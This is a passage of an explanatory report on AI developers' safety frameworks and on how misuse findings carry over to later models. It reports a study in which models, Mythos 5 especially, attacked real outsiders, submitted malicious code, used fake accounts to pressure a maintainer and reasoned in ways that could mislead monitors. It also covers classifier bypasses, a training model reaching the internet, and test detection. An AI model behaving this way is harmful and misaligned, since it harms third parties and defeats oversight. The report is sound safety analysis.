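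A method that works once in a hundred attempts has a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row, so a successor could pass the clause's test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. The 50% standard would also be far too high for suspected work on a biological weapon. Because the clause covers only break-ins, neither the avian influenza research nor any of the influence operations would have triggered it. A developer would need several clauses, or a broader one that would be harder to apply consistently.

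Any promise of this kind also gives a developer a reason not to look for misuse, because investigating less will trigger fewer restrictions. The developer could reduce this problem by promising a minimum amount of searching, such as a monthly review of a random sample of traffic, and letting an outside reviewer check that it happened.

### Why Anthropic replaced fixed requirements with goals

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had contained its best-known conditional commitments. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than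 the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly, but missing a goal does not by itself stop a release.

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

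This is a serious problem for any commitment whose condition takes months to establish. Anthropic had introduced safeguards as a precaution while it was uncertain, but found that its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

The second reason was that a single company could not meet the strictest requirements while governments were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher safety levels easy to meet, but thought this would undermine their purpose.

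Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause in case a less careful competitor was about to take the lead. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar provision, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

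Critics argue that companies move thresholds when the thresholds start to constrain them. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite gives this argument some support, because it came 19 days after the company released a model that it could not clear with its tests alone. In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and later judged that its models did not meet the new one. But the timing also fits Anthropic's explanation, since a company only learns that a threshold is ambiguous when a model gets close to it.

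*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI models have now met or nearly met the conditions for a pause that people would have set in 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developer's goals. It concludes that companies should pause development as if they had promised to. Someone writing in 2020 could easily have chosen poor conditions, and Karnofsky warned that even the commitments of 2024 might later look ill-conceived or irrelevant. Still, a commitment does little to constrain a company that can revise every condition after a model meets it.

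Anthropic's reasons are convincing for protections against foreign intelligence services, which may require help from governments, but much less convincing for a promise like ExampleCo's. A company can try a known attack on its next model without anyone's help and without losing much ground to competitors.

### How often companies announce such changes

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much outsiders can learn about such changes from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones, across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or the required consequence, then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account of a revision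 would know that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Developers did not mention the specific change in 252 of 392 cases of material change, or 64%. In 134 of these cases, the developer mentioned only the general type of commitment. In the other 118, or 30% of the total, it did not mention the change at all. The table shows the eight revisions for which developers published an account.

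| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
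| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Across the twelve revisions, including four that xAI released without an account of the changes, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Anthropic's version 3.0, the February rewrite, had the most material changes of any revision. Zhu found that Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but never mentioned 27 of the 86 changes. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. For most of its other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all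 five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three.

The exact percentages are uncertain. AI models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did most of the initial coding and all the checks on its reliability, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, though using a different coder would have changed the main figures by only a few percentage points. The study also weights every commitment equally, so dropping a minor reporting duty counts as much as dropping a promise to pause training. Zhu does not claim that companies meant to hide anything.

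California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring one. The last sentence of ExampleCo's clause would also help with a promise about misuse, because it would prevent a later revision from weakening the promise for a model already in use.

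### OpenAI's reviews before wider use

OpenAI has kept fixed thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but the commitment doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or how soon OpenAI must act.

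OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in hacking and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied the threshold instead of moving it, but it made the announcement only two days before releasing the model. Later that month, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Smith (2026) in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. That decision is better evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large commercial cost.

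OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about whether a system is safe enough. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants use similar arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said it was still working toward full safety cases, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze.

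OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes three stages: research in isolated systems, use by employees, and release to customers. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is too weak. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

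Under an if-then commitment, a developer can release a model as long as nobody has shown that the condition holds, so slow evidence favors release. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence should count against release. How much this helps depends on what reviewers accept as evidence. If they are reassured by a lack of reported misuse only a few weeks after the previous model's release, slow evidence will again favor release.

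OpenAI has also promised to investigate any safeguard failure after release, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose the incident where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The promise is close to a conditional commitment about misuse, with a trigger, an action and a decision-maker. But it has no stated deadline, and "appropriate" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

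An incident on September 20 shows how much time a response decided in advance can save. A model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI described in November, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A computer can check that condition, but an investigator still has to decide whether a group of accounts belongs to spies or security testers.

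## Carrying findings from one model to the next

ExampleCo's clause would require the company to try a known attack on its next model before release. That is worth doing only if findings about one model apply to the next. How far they apply depends on whether they concern the attackers, the safeguards or the model's abilities. Most misuse cases contain findings about all three, so investigators have to separate them before anyone can reuse them.

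### Findings about attackers

Findings about attackers still apply almost entirely after a new model is released, because the release doesn't change who the attackers are or how they like to work. The clues that helped Anthropic attribute the 2025 espionage campaign, such as the group's working hours, would also help investigators recognize the group on any later Claude model or a competitor's.

Some of attackers' habits are responses to one model, though. A group may split a job into twenty pieces because the old model refuses anything larger. If the new model accepts the job in five pieces, investigators who search for the old pattern may miss it. Attackers may also attempt more with a stronger model, even if they have only used the old one to write phishing emails.

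### Findings about safeguards

A weakness in a safeguard carries over to the next model if the developer reuses that safeguard. For example, the setting that turned off the biological classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms was a fault in the platforms rather than in any model, so replacing one Claude model with the next did not fix it. Anyone who noticed it with one model would have had good reason to expect it with the next.

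It is harder to predict whether a weakness in a model's own refusals will carry over to the next model. Those refusals come from training, and each new model is trained differently, so the developer has to test whether a story that got past the old model's refusals also works on the new one.

Evidence that a safeguard failed also carries over to the next model better than evidence that it worked. One successful bypass shows that a classifier has a gap, and the gap will probably still be there when the same classifier protects a successor. Six months of holding up shows only that the classifier stopped the methods people tried on it. A more capable successor may attract more determined attackers, and each request that gets past the classifier can do more harm. The product could therefore become riskier even if the classifier's error rate stays the same.

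### Findings about capability

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step half the time. The attack works about once in a thousand attempts. If attackers try it 100 times, there is a 91% chance that they all fail and the developer sees no harm. If the new model completes each step 80% of the time, about 11 of another 100 attempts will succeed. The developer's record of no harm from the old model was accurate, but the developer could not use it to put an upper limit on what attackers could do with the new one.

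Past harm is much more informative. If attackers succeed 11 times in 100 with a model that completes 80% of the steps, they should succeed about 60 times with one that completes 95%. Given the same access and safeguards, they should do at least as well with any successor that is no worse at each step. The espionage group broke into several organizations with a model no newer than Opus 4.1, so Anthropic had good reason to expect that Opus 4.5, behind the same safeguards, would let attackers do at least as much.

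These conditions don't always hold. A model that scores better overall can be worse at a particular task, and a developer may give a more capable model stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The inference is a sensible starting assumption, but tests can overturn it.

A model's failure on a test can quickly become a poor guide to what newer versions can do. UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that no model had completed the range called Cooling Tower until May 2026, when a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced the model only about a month earlier, and the newer version had the same name. Even ten failures in a row would be weak evidence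 that a model can't complete a range, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of failing all ten attempts.

### Four ways to reuse a confirmed case

A confirmed case of misuse gives engineers requests that a real attacker sent, which may differ from anything their testers would have invented. They can write variations on those requests, add harmless requests that look similar, and retrain the misuse classifier on both. The retrained classifier can then screen requests to both old and new models.

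Developers can easily overestimate how well retraining a classifier has worked. Suppose a developer has 500 harmful conversations from ten groups and sets aside 50 at random to test the new classifier. Most of the 50 will closely resemble training conversations from the same groups. Setting aside every conversation from one group is a harder test and a better guide to how the classifier will handle a new group. Retraining also does little about cases like the dating-app fraud in Anthropic's September report, in which no single conversation looked harmful.

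Investigators need their records of banned users ready before a new model launches. They can then link returning attackers to banned accounts by checking new accounts for the same payment details, network addresses, uploaded files and distinctive wording.

One matching clue is rarely enough to identify a returning attacker. Suppose that one new account in 10,000 belongs to a returning attacker, and that half of those attackers use a known proxy (a server that hides the user's location), compared with one in 1,000 other users. An account that uses the proxy then has only about a 5% chance of belonging to a returning attacker, which would justify a closer look but not a ban. If the account also matches on a second, unrelated clue that is just as distinctive, the chance rises to 96%. This method also fails against hackers who use stolen API keys.

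A developer could list serious unresolved findings about earlier models in the next system card. For each one, the card could state whether the new model has the same safeguard, whether testers tried the attacker's method on it, and what investigators still don't know. Anthropic did something similar for its claims about misalignment in the card for Fable 5.1. ExampleCo, for instance, might write that testers tried the hospital group's method 200 times on the successor to Sample-4, that it worked twice, and that the company still doesn't know whether the group breached a hospital.

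Like an interim risk note, an entry should stay in force until the developer resolves the finding, and it can leave out any method that would help attackers.

Engineers can turn a misuse incident into a test for a new model. They rebuild the incident in a simulated environment, replace the victims' systems with imitations, decide what counts as a failure, and run the model through it many times. Replaying the attacker's recorded messages makes the test too easy, because a real attacker who meets a refusal will rephrase the request. A person or another model has to play the attacker and adapt to the new model's responses.

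Rebuilding an incident as a test takes more work than the other methods, but the developer can then run the test on every later model, so an old case provides evidence about each new release. After models by mistake reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic rebuilt the incident involving Mythos 5 as a simulation and tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in it.

Investigators who discover a new problem can also check older models for it. In its wider search for such incidents, Anthropic first scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. A developer could search for an attacker's method in the same way if it still had the records.

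### How UK AISI replayed an incident on newer models

The most detailed published replay concerns a model's own conduct, not misuse by a person. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could attack a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, states that in 10 of 122 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

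In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

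UK AISI published its study of the incident on October 23, 87 days after detecting it. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had come out by then, so the researchers could include both. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated experiments, run without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

#### Replaying the incident itself

During a long task, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript of the worst run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had it summarized. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program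 made up the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that it would be. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

All the models in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often.

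Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the test's designers, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could mislead a monitor that reads it, because it makes the attack look permitted.

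#### Testing 100 similar situations

A replay covers only one situation, so the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target, a record of failed attempts to break into it, and the opportunity to attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

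| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
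| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the scores support very different predictions about their successors. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable successor might well go through with it. OpenAI's next two flagships went through with the attack in 7% and 32% of runs. Some of that rise is hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. It might behave differently if it thought they were real.

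The improvement from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models is also uncertain. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or better at detecting such tests.

Mythos 5.1 did very well in the 100 challenges but frequently attacked in the replay, probably because the replay began with an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned and prepared, so the newer model only had to continue it. A developer that ran only one of the two experiments would have misjudged Mythos 5.1, which is a good reason to test both the exact incident and a range of similar ones.

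A test built from a misuse case should include runs with the safeguards on, because attackers have to get past them, and it should mainly measure how much help the attacker got. It would still matter if the model suspected it was being tested, because it might then refuse a tester but help a real attacker who sent the same request.

### A register of assumptions

Tests on the next model do not by themselves show which parts of an earlier risk assessment are out of date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping a record of the assumptions behind a risk model, a structured estimate of how AI could lead to harm. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and deals mainly with catastrophic misuse.

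Such a model rests on many assumptions, including how often attackers try a given method, how much expertise each step takes, how well defenses work, and how much practical help AI provides. Its builders usually choose these values once, at the start. Jackson and colleagues propose recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. When a threat report or a new set of usage logs arrives, whoever maintains the model can then see which assumptions it affects. ExampleCo's register might look like this:

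| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking classifier catches jobs split across accounts | Tests before release | Low, since the hospital case | A new classifier |
| Attackers need an expert to move through a hospital's network | Interviews with eight specialists | Medium | A successor that does better on hacking tests |
| Fewer than one in ten banned users return within a month | A year of account records | High | A rise in linked accounts |

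Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally thought that a fixed schedule was not enough on its own, and that important changes in the evidence should trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the failure of a central assumption. Jackson and colleagues argue that updating only on a fixed schedule can leave a risk model out of date when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't.

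At Anthropic's median interval of 70 days, flagship releases alone could trigger about five updates a year. Fully reassessing the risks each time would be a heavy burden, but with a register, staff could review only the assumptions the new model affects. Reviews on fixed dates are still useful as a backstop because some changes happen without an event to trigger an update. The price of misusing a model can fall gradually, and attackers may have found a method that nobody has detected.

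A register would probably have missed the assumption that Anthropic's classifiers were running on the human feedback platforms, because Anthropic overlooked those platforms in its February report. People record only the assumptions they know they are making. An outside reviewer who asks where each safeguard runs could find some of the assumptions they miss.

Jackson and colleagues also don't specify who would maintain the risk model. That person needs access to usage logs and investigations, and the authority to act on them. Few people outside a developer have either. Workshop participants also worried that risk modeling has too few resources to keep up with new risks. Monitoring has received little attention even in research on risk management. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, left it out of their long survey of open problems to keep the scope manageable.

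### Evidence that loses weight with age

A register shows which evidence supports an assumption, but not how far to trust evidence from two models ago. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose treating evidence as expiring. They define confidence as a number from 0 to 1 measuring how well the available evidence justifies a decision, such as releasing a system or continuing to run it. An organization should go ahead only if its confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance, which should be higher when a mistake would do more harm.

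Without new evidence, confidence falls over time. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a formula for exponential decay:

C(t) ≈ C₀ × e^(−λt)

Here C₀ is the confidence at the start, t is the time since then, and λ is the rate of decay, which depends on the system and its surroundings.

Suppose a developer starts with a confidence of 0.9 that a classifier is good enough, requires at least 0.6, and loses half its confidence every 180 days. The decay rate λ is then 0.693/180, or about 0.00385 per day. Confidence falls to 0.69 after 70 days, drops below 0.6 after about 105 days, and reaches 0.52 after 140 days. If the developer releases a model every 70 days, the original tests justify using the classifier on the first successor, but the developer needs new tests before using it on the second. If confidence halves every 70 days instead, it drops below 0.6 after about 41 days, before the first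 successor is released.

Srivastava and Sah describe the formula as illustrative rather than derived. They note that real evidence often loses value in sudden drops, for example when a competing system appears or the rules change, and that a more faithful model would let λ vary. They have not tested their framework on real decisions, and it doesn't specify how to combine confidence from different kinds of evidence. It also doesn't cover cases where someone manipulates the evidence, which is a serious gap for misuse because attackers try to hide what they are doing.

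The result is sensitive to details that nobody has measured. Srivastava and Sah claim more generally that confidence falls toward the level it would have with no evidence, which need not be zero. If that level were 0.3 in the example, and the part of confidence above it halved every 180 days, confidence would reach the threshold after 180 days instead of 105.

A single rate of decay also fits misuse evidence badly, because findings seldom become obsolete through age alone. Evidence that a classifier works may stay good for months, then lose most of its value when the developer replaces the classifier. Evidence that a model cannot complete an attack loses most of its relevance when a stronger successor comes out, but evidence that attackers completed one with a weaker model should lose hardly any. A developer that discounted all three at the same rate would gradually dismiss its most alarming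 findings just because they were old.

Expiry dates are more useful when they apply only to reassuring evidence. A developer could set an expiry date for every claim that a safeguard works or that a model lacks some ability, and list the events that would end the claim sooner. Findings of actual harm would stay in force until someone showed that the method that caused the harm no longer worked.

### How developers' frameworks score on using late findings

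By late 2025, few developers had promised to carry findings from one model to the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

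Three parts of the assessment bear on findings that arrive after release:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Developers at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
| A way to feed those risks back into risk models | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |
| Monitoring of whether safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | At least 6 of 12 |

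Meta did best at feeding new risks back into its testing because it allowed for "entirely new risk domains" and promised to design new tests for threats it discovered. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could miss harmful abilities at lower levels. It would also miss an attacker who uses the model for only some steps and does the rest by hand, as many attackers in the threat reports did.

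Developers with low scores may still use what they learn, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. A company that uses misuse cases to improve its detection, as OpenAI says it does, would get no credit for this if its framework didn't mention it. Two of the three criteria also concern new kinds of risk, whereas most of the misuse that developers find is familiar. The scores measure how much outsiders can hold a company to, which was very little for most of the twelve.

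The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic must now describe lapses in safeguards in each Risk Report, which might raise its score for monitoring them.
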